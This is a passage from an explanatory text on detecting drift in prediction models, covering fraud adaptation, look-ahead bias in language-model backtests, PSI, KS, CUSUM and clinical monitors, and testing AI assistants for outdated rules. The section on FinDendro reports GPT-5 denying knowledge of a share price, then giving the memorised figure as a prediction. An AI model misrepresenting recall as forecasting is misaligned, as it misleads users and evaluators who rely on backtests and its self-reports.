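Fraudsters, unlike patients, try to avoid detection by changing their methods. Suppose a bank's model learns that card payments above $500 from a new device are often fraudulent, so the bank starts to block them. Criminals who notice may switch to payments of $200, which the model rates as safe because similar payments in its training data were safe.

When a bank blocks a payment, it may also never learn whether the payment was genuine unless the customer complains. If the bank treats all blocked payments as fraud when it retrains the model, it will reinforce the model's mistakes. If it leaves them out, the new model will have few recent examples of the fraud that the old one stopped.

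A trading model can lose its value when traders act on the patterns it finds. If a model finds that a certain kind of share usually rises on Fridays, traders who use it will buy on Thursday. Their purchases raise Thursday's price and leave less profit for Friday. The pattern fades faster as more money is traded on it, so even an accurate test on past prices may overstate future returns.

Borrowers can adapt too. Someone who knows that scores depend on card utilization can pay down a card just before applying for a mortgage and borrow on it again afterwards. Their score is higher when they apply, although their long-term ability to repay has hardly changed.

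### Instruments without a history

A new financial product has no past prices or defaults for a model to learn from. Analysts therefore often use the history of a similar product as a proxy, but the two products may behave differently under stress.

SOFR replaced dollar LIBOR in most contracts, but the New York Fed has published it only since April 2018, so a bank modelling SOFR loans over a longer period might have used LIBOR's history. LIBOR included the risk that a bank would not repay another bank, which SOFR largely excludes because it is a rate on secured loans. In the second half of March 2020, three-month dollar LIBOR rose by about half a percentage point while SOFR fell almost to zero. A model based on LIBOR would have predicted higher interest income from SOFR loans just as that income fell.

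Changing the terms of an existing product can create a similar problem. In 2021, nobody had data on how millions of homeowners would behave after a long penalty-free payment pause. New York Fed researchers estimated in Liberty Street Economics that if everyone in forbearance who was not paying fell seriously behind when it ended, the share of mortgage borrowers at least 90 days overdue would rise from 0.9% to about 3.8%. The nearest precedent was the Great Recession, when the share exceeded 6%. The researchers considered a repeat improbable because home equity was at a record high in 2021, so struggling owners could sell their homes to repay their mortgages. Many owners could not do this in the Great Recession because house prices had collapsed.

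### Why testing a language model on the past can mislead

Financial firms usually test a forecasting method with a backtest, which applies it to past data as if the outcomes were unknown. The result means little if a language model has already learned those outcomes, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias. For example, a bank might use a model released in 2025 to forecast loan losses as of March 2020. The model may have learned from its training data that payment relief kept reported losses low. If so, it will seem to withstand a shock that misled other models, but it will not have this advantage in the next shock.

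#### The Profit Mirage experiments

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five systems that use a language model to trade shares. All five ran on GPT-4o, whose stated knowledge cutoff is October 2023. They compared the systems' performance in six months of 2021 with the last six months of 2024, choosing periods in which the market rose by similar amounts (13.8% and 13.4%). In the later period, the systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower, and their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51% to 62% lower.

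Memorization could explain the difference, but two periods are a small sample. Developers may also have designed the systems around patterns that worked in earlier years, which would lower later returns even if GPT-4o had memorized nothing.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose 30 important dates between January 2022 and June 2023 for each of ten large US companies. They then removed or changed events such as earnings reports, replaced real prices with averages or random sequences, and altered other financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same, depending on the system. Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the systems mostly repeat memorized information.

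That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A system that always predicted a rise would have 100% of its predictions unchanged without remembering anything. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would have helped, because memory could not explain unchanged predictions for those dates.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Researchers trained two small models on financial data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on shares from the first half of 2022. Training raised accuracy from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, but lowered it by about a fifth on newer data the models had not seen.

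#### Whether models know what they know

One way to prevent look-ahead bias would be to have the model identify outcomes it learned in training and leave those out of the test. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 US financial facts from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

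The researchers first asked the model to pick the correct value from a list. In a separate question, they asked it to pick a value and label its answer as known or guessed. To measure knowledge, they left out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also gave rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight, because "unchanged" is the right answer in 78% of months. After these corrections, guessing scores about 27%.

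| Model | Correct answers | Says it knows | Correct when it says it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |

The first two columns are not exactly comparable, because the first covers only the 1,340 facts that remained after the corrections and the second covers all 2,226. A clearer comparison splits the same 1,340 facts at each model's knowledge cutoff. Among the facts GPT-5 reported as unknown, it was right on 75% of those from before its cutoff and 33% of those from after it. A backtest that kept only the facts GPT-5 reported as unknown would therefore still contain many outcomes it had learned.

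GPT-5 may have been unsure rather than wrong about itself, since people also call half-remembered answers guesses. The remembered outcome raises a backtest's score either way.

Telling the model to imagine an earlier date did not help either. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before the outcome, the share of answers presented as known results fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. In one answer, GPT-5 disclaimed any knowledge of Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the correct figure, $55.51, as a prediction. Someone who saw only the results for months covered by the training data could mistake recall for forecasting skill. With the imagined date, 82% of the answers labelled as predictions were right for those months, compared with 39% of all answers for later months.

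The results also cast doubt on the recall figures in *Profit Mirage*, which reports that GPT-4o and two other models averaged 85% on questions about exact share prices. On FinDendro, GPT-4o chose the right share price from four options 33% of the time. FinDendro covers a longer period, including months after GPT-4o's cutoff, but multiple choice should be much easier than recalling a price to within 1%.

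#### Choosing a clean test period

Qian and colleagues recommend measuring when a model's knowledge ends and testing it only on later periods. They found that stated cutoffs were generally cautious, with Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ending ten quarters before its stated cutoff. But Li and colleagues, who built FinCutBench, point out that developers do not all define these dates the same way, so a tester cannot assume that every stated cutoff is cautious.

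Another option is to backtest with a model trained only on text from before a fixed date. Qian and colleagues tested such models, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. They are too weak to show whether a large model trained this way would give a fair backtest.

Waiting for new data to test a model on works better for share prices than for loans, because loan outcomes take longer to observe. If a model's knowledge extends to June 2026, a bank that tests it on later loans and tracks each one for 24 months will not have its first complete results until mid-2028.

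## Detecting drift with statistics

A bank that must wait two years for complete loan outcomes can still compare this month's applicants with those its model was trained on. A statistical monitor automates such comparisons and raises an alarm when a difference passes a chosen limit. Some monitors need only the model's inputs, which are available immediately, while others also need outcomes, so they react later but can check whether the predictions were right.

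A monitor can fail by raising false alarms or by detecting a real change late or never. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but usually delays detection.

### The population stability index

Lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the distribution of one variable at two times. The variable can be an input such as income, or the credit score itself. The analyst divides it into k bands and calculates:

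PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

Here q_j is the share of customers in band j when the lender built the model, and P_j is the share now. Suppose the lender chose four bands that each held 25% of customers, and the shares are now 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Band | Expected share | Observed share | Difference | ln(observed / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
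| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.23 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. The PSI of 0.23 here therefore counts as a small change, even though band 4 has lost more than half of its share.

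*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes these limits to Lewis, who wrote a textbook on credit scoring in the 1990s. They are a rule of thumb that ignores the number of customers and the number of bands. When nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of customers roughly follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of bands, if the expected shares are treated as exact. With ten bands and a sample of 50 customers, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.34 about one time in 20. With 10,000 customers, that threshold falls to 0.0017. A PSI of 0.23 could easily be noise in a small branch's monthly figures, while a real change at a large bank could produce a PSI far below 0.10.

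The index also becomes infinite if a band that used to have customers is now empty, or the reverse. It doesn't measure the direction of a shift either. If the shares in the example were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% instead, the PSI would still be 0.23, although customers would have moved towards the opposite end of the scale.

Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the example it is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80, so 80% of the two distributions coincide. The overlap is easier to explain to a manager, but it does not show whether the other 20% makes the predictions worse.

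### Two-sample tests and classifiers

A two-sample test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the difference as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the PSI example, the cumulative shares were originally 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% and are now 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, so the largest gap is 20 percentage points.

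Unlike the PSI limits, such a test accounts for sample size, but in large samples it reacts to trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so most analysts would call the change statistically significant, but it would hardly matter for lending. Some banks have even larger samples because they recalculate the risk of millions of existing customers every month.

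The KS test compares one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in how variables are related. For example, a hospital might have as many old patients and as many diabetic patients as before, but far more patients who are both. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change because it uses all the variables at once. It compares how similar records are within each sample with how similar they are between the two samples.

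Analysts can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using part of each group for training and the rest for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should do no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5. If it does better, the two groups differ, and the variables it relies on suggest how they differ.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared a classifier with a kernel test related to MMD and with multiple KS tests, using shifts simulated in a collection of 130,486 retinal images. With 500 images from each group for training and 500 for testing, the classifier always detected a shift towards patients with other illnesses or towards certain levels of image quality. A shift in patients' sex, which is not visible to the eye in these images, was much harder to detect. The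 classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect it 79% of the time, and the other tests failed.

### Rolling calibration

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can compare them with the predicted risks. It calculates the calibration measures described earlier for a window of recent patients, then moves the window forward and repeats this.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* monitored survival models for patients admitted with COVID-19 in New York. The researchers measured calibration over a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the models when miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated models always performed better than the originals.

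Window size affects the delay. If the death rate suddenly doubled from 5% to 10%, the first window after the change would contain 1,500 earlier patients and 500 later ones, with an average rate of 6.25%. A smaller window would show more of the change, but its rate would also vary more by chance. Because the study measured 28-day survival, waiting for outcomes added another four weeks to the delay.

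In *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) proposed an early alternative to fixed windows. Their system keeps a calibration curve, which relates predicted risks to observed ones, and adjusts it slightly as each new outcome arrives. An adaptive window then checks for growing miscalibration, lengthening while the errors stay stable and dropping its older part when the newer part differs. The aim was to update a model when its calibration gets worse rather than on a fixed schedule. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, a framework from 2024, treats this kind of response as one part of maintenance, alongside measures that hospitals take before performance falls.

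### Cumulative sums

A small, lasting change may never produce one alarming month. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects it by adding up the monthly excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ0 − k)

Here x_t is the measurement in period t, μ0 is its expected value, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at 0 and cannot fall below it, so a long good period does not hide a later problem. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

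Suppose a model predicts that 20 of every 1,000 loans will default each month, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 24. A common choice for k is half that increase, or 2. The lender sets h at 8.

| Month | Defaults per 1,000 (x_t) | x_t − 20 − 2 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 26 | 4 | 10, alarm |

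Though no month is far above 20, the excesses from four high months in a row add up. With h at 4, the alarm would have come in month 4, but there would also be more false alarms in normal times.

This chart detects only increases. Detecting drift in a model like EuroSCORE, which came to predict too many deaths, requires a second sum that adds up μ0 − k − x_t. The expected value also has to match the model's current predictions. If the lender starts to accept riskier applicants and the model correctly predicts 24 defaults, a chart still set to 20 will raise a false alarm.

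### Delays and false alarms in recent comparisons

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, compared five input monitors over simulated 30-day periods. He drew a random batch each day from census records with 14 variables and counted the days with an alarm even though nothing had changed. In other runs he gradually shifted people's ages over ten days. The table shows four of the monitors. Its last two columns give the share of drift days with an alarm and the average delay before the first alarm, both for batches of 200.

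| Monitor | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | 10-year shift in age | 20-year shift in age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, limit 0.2 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 66%, 3.6 days | 84%, 2.6 days |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 68%, 4.2 days | 90%, 2.0 days |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | Not detected | 46%, 6.4 days |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | Not detected | Not detected |

With small batches, the PSI raised an alarm every day, as expected from its dependence on sample size. The KS test had the best balance. The classifier did much worse than in the retinal study, probably because Singh used a simple classifier with small batches and changed only one variable, which favours tests that check each variable separately. MMD was also at a disadvantage because the 13 unchanged variables diluted the change in age.

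A working system would probably raise more false alarms than Singh found. One test a day at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the KS test averaged 0.2. Singh drew the daily batches from the same records as the reference data, which may have made the two unusually similar. Real applicants also vary by weekday and season.

#### Monitors in clinical data

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients from seven hospitals in Toronto. Its monitor does not need patient outcomes because it applies maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the outputs of a model that predicts death within two weeks. Every day in the simulated deployment, the monitor compared patients from a 14-day window with earlier patients.

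The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). These changes mattered because the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which helps to diagnose heart attacks. The new test may have had little effect on the model's predictions, so this was not necessarily a failure. The monitor also detected no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but with 14-day windows it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

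Subasri and colleagues do not report detection delays or a false-alarm rate. A 1% significance level worked best for them. At that level, daily tests over their 18-month simulation would produce about five false alarms by chance, probably in clusters because neighbouring windows share most of their patients.

*KAISEN* (2026) gives such figures for clinical risk models, but for drift that the researchers inserted themselves. They ran the test 48 times, 16 times with each of three random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of an experiment. At the middle of three alarm thresholds, the monitor detected the drift in 40 runs and missed it in 8. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in 5 runs with the same seed, so a hospital that tested the monitor with only one of the other seeds would have seen none.

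A stricter threshold reduced false alarms but lengthened the delay in detecting drift. The average understates this delay because it excludes runs in which the monitor never detected the drift. *KAISEN* does not recommend a standard threshold. A hospital would have to set an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, using its own data from a stable period, and weigh the work of checking false alarms against the harm from detecting drift late.

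#### Monitors that watch errors

Other monitors track a model's error rate as outcomes arrive. ADWIN uses an adaptive window, Page–Hinkley is related to the cumulative sum, and DDM compares the current error rate with the lowest so far. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) found that ADWIN detected true changes most often but was prone to false alarms, while Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms.

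*What Changed?* (2026) compared such monitors after trying to adjust each to raise no false alarms on data without drift. DDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley avoided them only at a threshold that missed every change in SEA, a standard artificial data stream, and ADWIN missed 60% of those changes. The two studies disagree about DDM, which suggests that its false-alarm rate depends heavily on the data and settings. A lender or hospital would have to test a monitor on its own records before relying on a published ranking.

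### Why input monitors cannot see a rule change

An input monitor compares P(X) at two times, so it cannot detect a new rule that changes only P(Y|X), however many records it receives. For example, when the American definition of hypertension changed in 2017, the PSI for blood-pressure readings would have stayed near zero, even though a model based on the old definition was now wrong about many people. Monitoring the model's outputs would not help either, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

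A monitor that uses outcomes can detect the change only if the outcomes follow the new rule. In the hypertension example, doctors using the new rule would diagnose the condition more often than the model did, and a calibration check would soon show the gap. But the hospital's software might generate the outcome labels by marking every patient with a reading of at least 140/90. The labels and the model would then both follow the old rule, and the monitor would find no discrepancy until someone updated the labels.

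Some rule changes do affect the inputs. Xiong and colleagues point out that a change in clinical practice or coding can alter both the inputs and the definition of the outcome. A new guideline might lead doctors to order a test more often, and an input monitor could detect that. However, the inputs change only after people change their behaviour, and the monitor cannot show what the correct output now is.

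#### Alarms without harm

The inputs can also shift without making a model worse. If a hospital opens a clinic for older patients, the change in age will set off a drift alarm, even if the model predicts their risks as well as it predicts other patients'.

Errors can also increase without concept shift. If the new patients are harder to predict, the error rate rises even though P(Y|X) is unchanged. In *What Changed?*, all the error-based monitors raised alarms on a stream with only covariate shift. Someone relying on those alarms could wrongly conclude that the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed and that the model needed retraining.

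Some alarms are justified but easy to misread. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit score that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for advertising, which adds one enquiry to every file. A lender using the score might take the resulting PSI alarm to mean that riskier people are applying, although the applicants are the same. The researchers classify this as a measurement problem that does not truly affect the model's accuracy. But by their own account, the model would now rate people as riskier than they are, so the lender should still correct the problem.

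### When outcomes come late

Results can be unclear even after the full outcome period. If a lender expects 5 defaults among 100 new customers over 12 months, chance alone would produce 10 or more about 3% of the time, so the lender would need many more customers to tell a moderately bad model from bad luck.

A proxy outcome that arrives sooner, such as a payment 30 days late, shortens the wait, but its relation to the real outcome can change. Pandemic payment relief, for example, kept both late payments and defaults off credit reports, so a proxy based on those reports would have looked reassuring.

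*TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends monitoring the distribution of predicted risks, the model's confidence and the inputs while outcomes are missing. All of these depend only on the inputs, so they are not true proxies for the outcome, and they also cannot detect rule changes. The review therefore combines them with periodic checks on newly collected patient data. A hospital might have doctors review a random sample of recent records each month. Their judgments would arrive sooner than routine outcome data and could apply the newest definition, but their time is expensive and a small sample would reveal only large changes.

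### When treatment changes the outcome

A prediction model can also change the outcomes used to monitor it. It can seem to overestimate risk because doctors prevent some of the events it predicts.

The same effect can hide real drift. Suppose a model predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, and staff book them early follow-up appointments that prevent half of the returns. If the risk without follow-up rose to 80%, 40 patients would come back, as the model predicted. The model would look perfectly calibrated even though it underestimated the untreated risk by half. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* raises a similar concern that using T-MACS, a model for emergency patients with heart symptoms, can change how its inputs relate to the outcome.

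#### Monitoring untreated patients

One solution is to monitor only the patients who did not receive the extra treatment. Most of them have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate or AUC does not represent all patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a version of the cumulative sum to check whether outcomes at a given predicted risk have changed.

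The monitor works if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that doctors choose whom to treat using only the predicted risk and other recorded information that the monitor takes into account. The second is that doctors also use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, but the resulting bias stays the same over time. In a simulation where the bias changed at the same time as the patients' risks, the chance of detecting the drift fell by 30%.

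How quickly the monitor detects drift also depends on how much doctors trust the model. In another simulation, doctors who trusted it treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody else. If the drift mainly affected high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect it, because few of those patients went untreated. When the drift affected low-risk patients as well, trust made little difference.

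Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also applied the method to real data on nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm about an unchanged risk calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic.

#### Weighting and withheld alerts

Causal adjustment uses weights to make the untreated patients represent everyone. If doctors treat 80% of high-risk patients, each untreated one counts as five (1 divided by 0.2). If they treat 99%, each untreated one counts as 100, and a single unexpected outcome can distort the result. This problem is worse with a good model, because doctors follow it more closely. The hospital also needs an initial period of data to estimate how doctors choose treatments, and it cannot verify that it has recorded everything they consider.

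A hospital can avoid these problems by choosing at random which alerts to withhold or which patients get the extra treatment. The untreated patients then represent the rest. However, some patients go without help that might have prevented harm, so this is acceptable only where the benefit of treatment is uncertain or the risk is minor. Collecting enough data can also be slow. If a hospital flags 1,000 patients a month and withholds 2% of the alerts, it gains 20 untreated patients a month. It would need about 180, or nine months of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 40% to 30%.

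*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares these options in 12 simulated situations for a readmission model. It tests six monitors, three with randomized treatment and three without, alongside a naive monitor that ignores treatment.

The naive monitor was fastest when drift affected all patients, but this was because treatment had made the predictions look wrong as soon as the hospital started using the model. In other situations it was among the slowest. Randomization put more patients in the group that received follow-up and fewer in the group that didn't. It therefore sped up detection when drift affected the outcomes of patients with follow-up, and slowed it when drift affected those without. A hospital considering withholding alerts should first work out which patients a change is most likely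 to affect.

### Small groups and many variables

Drift in a small group can disappear in a hospital's overall figures. Suppose a group makes up 5% of 2,000 patients, and its true risk doubles from 10% to 20% while everyone else's stays at 10%. The overall rate rises only to 10.5%, well within the range of chance. Among the group's 100 patients, however, chance would be an unlikely explanation for 20 events instead of the expected 10.

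This matters when a model already works less well for some people. The eye-disease model in the retinal study found between 50% and 79% of cases that needed referral, depending on the patient's ethnicity. The 50% figure is imprecise because it came from a group that made up only about 1% of the images, and this imprecision is part of why small groups are hard to monitor.

Monitoring each group separately requires enough data to set a limit for each one. It also multiplies the number of tests, as does monitoring many inputs. If a monitor tests 14 independent variables at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Daily tests would produce a false alarm about every other day, and staff might stop looking at the alarms.

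The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 14 variables, each test uses a level of about 0.36% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% for each round of testing. However, smaller changes go undetected for longer. Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but his detailed results are identical with and without it, so his experiment does not show how large the benefit is.

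The correction for 14 variables also does not account for testing every day. Some methods are designed for constant checking. *What Changed?* reports that one of them, based on the mathematics of betting, raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect drift.

A pooled test checks the variables or groups together instead of testing each one separately. MMD and the classifier are pooled tests of inputs. They can detect changes in combinations of variables, but they may not show which variable changed, and they can miss a change in a single variable, as the experiment with ages showed.

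To monitor outcomes, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a pooled monitor that looks for overconfident predictions in several groups of patients at once. Among the monitors that accounted for treatment, it was consistently the most likely to detect drift, especially when the drift was small or affected few patients. But an alarm may concern only a very small group, or may occur because the model was never well calibrated for that group. Staff would have to examine the group's records to find out which.

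## Testing deployed assistants for out-of-date recommendations

Statistical monitors can miss a rule change entirely, but the authority that makes the change publishes it with a date. An organisation that runs an AI assistant can therefore start from the new rule and test whether the assistant applies it:

1. List the authorities whose rules bind the assistant's answers, such as a medical society, a tax office or a bank supervisor.
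2. Watch each authority for new versions, withdrawals and suspensions.
3. Extract every change that would alter an answer, with its effective date.
4. Write paired questions about each change, one that the new version governs and one that the old version governs.
5. Put the questions to the live system, through the interface that users see.
6. Sort the answers into current, superseded, mixed, other and declined.
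7. Have experts check a sample of the sorting.
8. Send each failure to a named person who is responsible for fixing it.
9. Retest after the correction.

Researchers have tried some steps of the procedure, namely extracting changes, writing questions and sorting answers, mostly for benchmarks. The remaining steps are largely proposals, and nobody appears to have published results from running the whole procedure on a deployed assistant.

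### A worked example from bank supervision

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies withdrew their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage models and issued a replacement. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a bank should review each model "at least annually". The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no fixed interval and instead bases the timing of checks on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

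The list of authorities needs to include the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), because each had issued or adopted the old guidance under its own reference number. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a handbook for examiners, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Someone who watched only the Federal Reserve could miss the withdrawal of the credit-scoring bulletin.

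A test question might read: "The Federal Reserve supervises a bank with $80 billion in assets. The bank last reviewed its mortgage default model in March 2025. As of May 2026, does US guidance on model risk set a minimum frequency for these reviews?" The table gives an invented example of each type of answer.

| Type | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Current | No. The April 2026 guidance sets no minimum, and the timing depends on the model and its use. |
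| Superseded | Yes. The bank should review every model at least once a year, so this review is overdue. |
| Mixed | New guidance replaced the 2011 letter in April 2026. Under it, the bank should review every model at least once a year. |
| Other | Yes. The bank should review every model once a quarter. |
| Declined | I can't confirm which guidance applies. Please ask your supervisor. |

The paired question moves both dates back a year. The correct answer becomes "yes, at least annually", and an assistant that answers "no" shows recency bias. It also helps to ask about a point that did not change, such as the expectation in both versions that banks validate models they buy from vendors. An assistant that gets this wrong too may simply know little about the subject.

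The question needs careful wording. If it asked whether the bank "must" review its model, "no" would be defensible under both versions, because both are guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) explains that many people had misread the old guidance as requiring a full validation every year, so a question about annual "validation" would test that misreading rather than the old rule. Such problems help explain why the legal experts working with Prior and colleagues rejected more than half of the questions a language model had drafted.

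### Stale-answer rate and time to correction

The stale-answer rate is the share of questions governed by the newer rule that the assistant answers with the superseded one:

stale-answer rate = superseded answers / all questions that the newer rule governs

Mixed answers are best reported separately, because some mention the old rule only as background, while others, like the one in the table, would lead the bank to follow it.

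The stale-answer rate should be reported with the share of questions the assistant declines, because an assistant that declines everything has a rate of zero. Suppose one assistant gives the old rule for 8% of the questions and declines half of them, while another gives the old rule for 16% and declines none. The first assistant's rate is half the second's, but both gave the old rule for 16% of the questions they answered.

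The time to correction measures how long users were exposed to the old rule:

time to correction = date the retest passes − the later of (effective date, launch date of the assistant)

Suppose a bank's staff notice the April guidance on 20 April and run their test questions on 24 April. The assistant fails, then passes a retest on 4 May. Counted from 17 April, the time to correction is 17 days, with 7 before the first test and 10 for the repair. Recording the two parts separately shows whether the organisation is slow to notice changes or slow to fix them. When an authority publishes a rule months before it applies, staff can prepare the questions and the new text in advance and reduce the time to correction to almost zero.

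### How many questions to ask

If the true stale-answer rate is p, the chance of seeing no stale answers in n independent questions is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. For 60 questions:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

An assistant that makes no out-of-date recommendations on 60 test questions could therefore still make them about 5% of the time. The table shows this upper limit for other numbers of questions.

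| Independent questions, none answered with the old rule | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single stale answer among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. If staff write ten questions about each of six changes, the ten answers about one change will tend to be right or wrong together, because the assistant either has the new text or does not. In the worst case, the 60 questions count as only six, and the limit is 39%. Asking the same question 60 times is even less informative. Repetition can still help test whether a model's scores are stable, and Prior and colleagues kept some questions that dealt with the same amendment in a different story for this purpose.

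The result also applies only to questions like the ones in the test. All of those questions concern rules that changed, so the assistant's rate of stale answers across all conversations should be much lower.

### Real conversations and log searches

Test questions often include details that real ones leave out. A bank employee is more likely to ask "We last checked our mortgage model in March last year, are we late?" than to name the guidance, the supervisor and the size of the bank. An assistant might answer the detailed version correctly but get the employee's version wrong, perhaps because its search software finds nothing relevant. So the operator should also have experts read a sample of real conversations and determine which rule applied to each.

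Reviewers can find relevant conversations faster by searching the logs for a subject, such as reviews of bank models, and drawing a random sample from the results. If 2% of all conversations depend on a recently changed rule (an invented figure), a reviewer sampling from the full logs would have to read about 3,000 to find 60 that depend on it. The narrower sample can be used to estimate how often the assistant gives out-of-date recommendations on that subject, although it leaves out conversations that the search missed.

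Searching for signs of the old rule is a different exercise, and it finds individual errors. Useful search terms include:

- Withdrawn treatments. Huang and colleagues note that the European urology guideline of 2025 dropped its recommendations for the drug sacituzumab govitecan, after the withdrawal of its US approval for urothelial cancer, the most common kind of bladder cancer. The search should combine the drug with the disease, since the withdrawal concerned only that use.
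- Old thresholds and amounts, such as "$15,000" near "standard deduction" for the 2025 tax year.
- Repealed section numbers and withdrawn documents. For the bank guidance these include SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for the 2011 letter, and OCC 2011-12, the OCC's number for the same text.

The number of matches cannot serve as a stale-answer rate, because some matches come from correct answers. An assistant is right to explain that SR 11-7 no longer applies, or to cite it for a review in 2024. The count can also miss stale answers, such as the superseded one in the table, which never mentions SR 11-7.

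### Finding the changes automatically

Organisations that follow hundreds of guidelines will want software to extract the changes. The largest trial of this approach is part of ChronoEvo, the benchmark of revised medical recommendations. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the text from before and after each of 379 guideline revisions, and it extracted 1,849 possible changes. It then checked these and kept the 1,709 where both texts supported the change and their recommendations on the same question differed in a clinically important way.

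That is encouraging about how much work software can do, but less so about whether it finds every change. The researchers told GPT-5 to prefer accuracy over finding everything, which suits a benchmark. A hospital would want the opposite balance, because a missed change never gets a test question, while an expert can reject a false one in a few minutes. The software also read only the first 120,000 characters of each document, so it could not have found changes near the end of a very long guideline. It found no changes in 71 of the 379 revisions. Some of those revisions may have changed nothing important, but the researchers did not have experts count the changes it missed.

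*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the guidelines of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which the society updates on a rolling schedule. When someone adds a guideline, the software scans it for explicit statements that it is an update. After the system drafts an answer, a model checks the draft for outdated claims and must quote the newer passage that contradicts each one. The software discards any warning without a quotation, which stops the checking model from relying on its own memory of the guidelines.

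This would work well for the bank guidance, because the agencies listed what they were withdrawing, but less well for a medical society that publishes new advice without mentioning the old.

### Language models as guideline checkers

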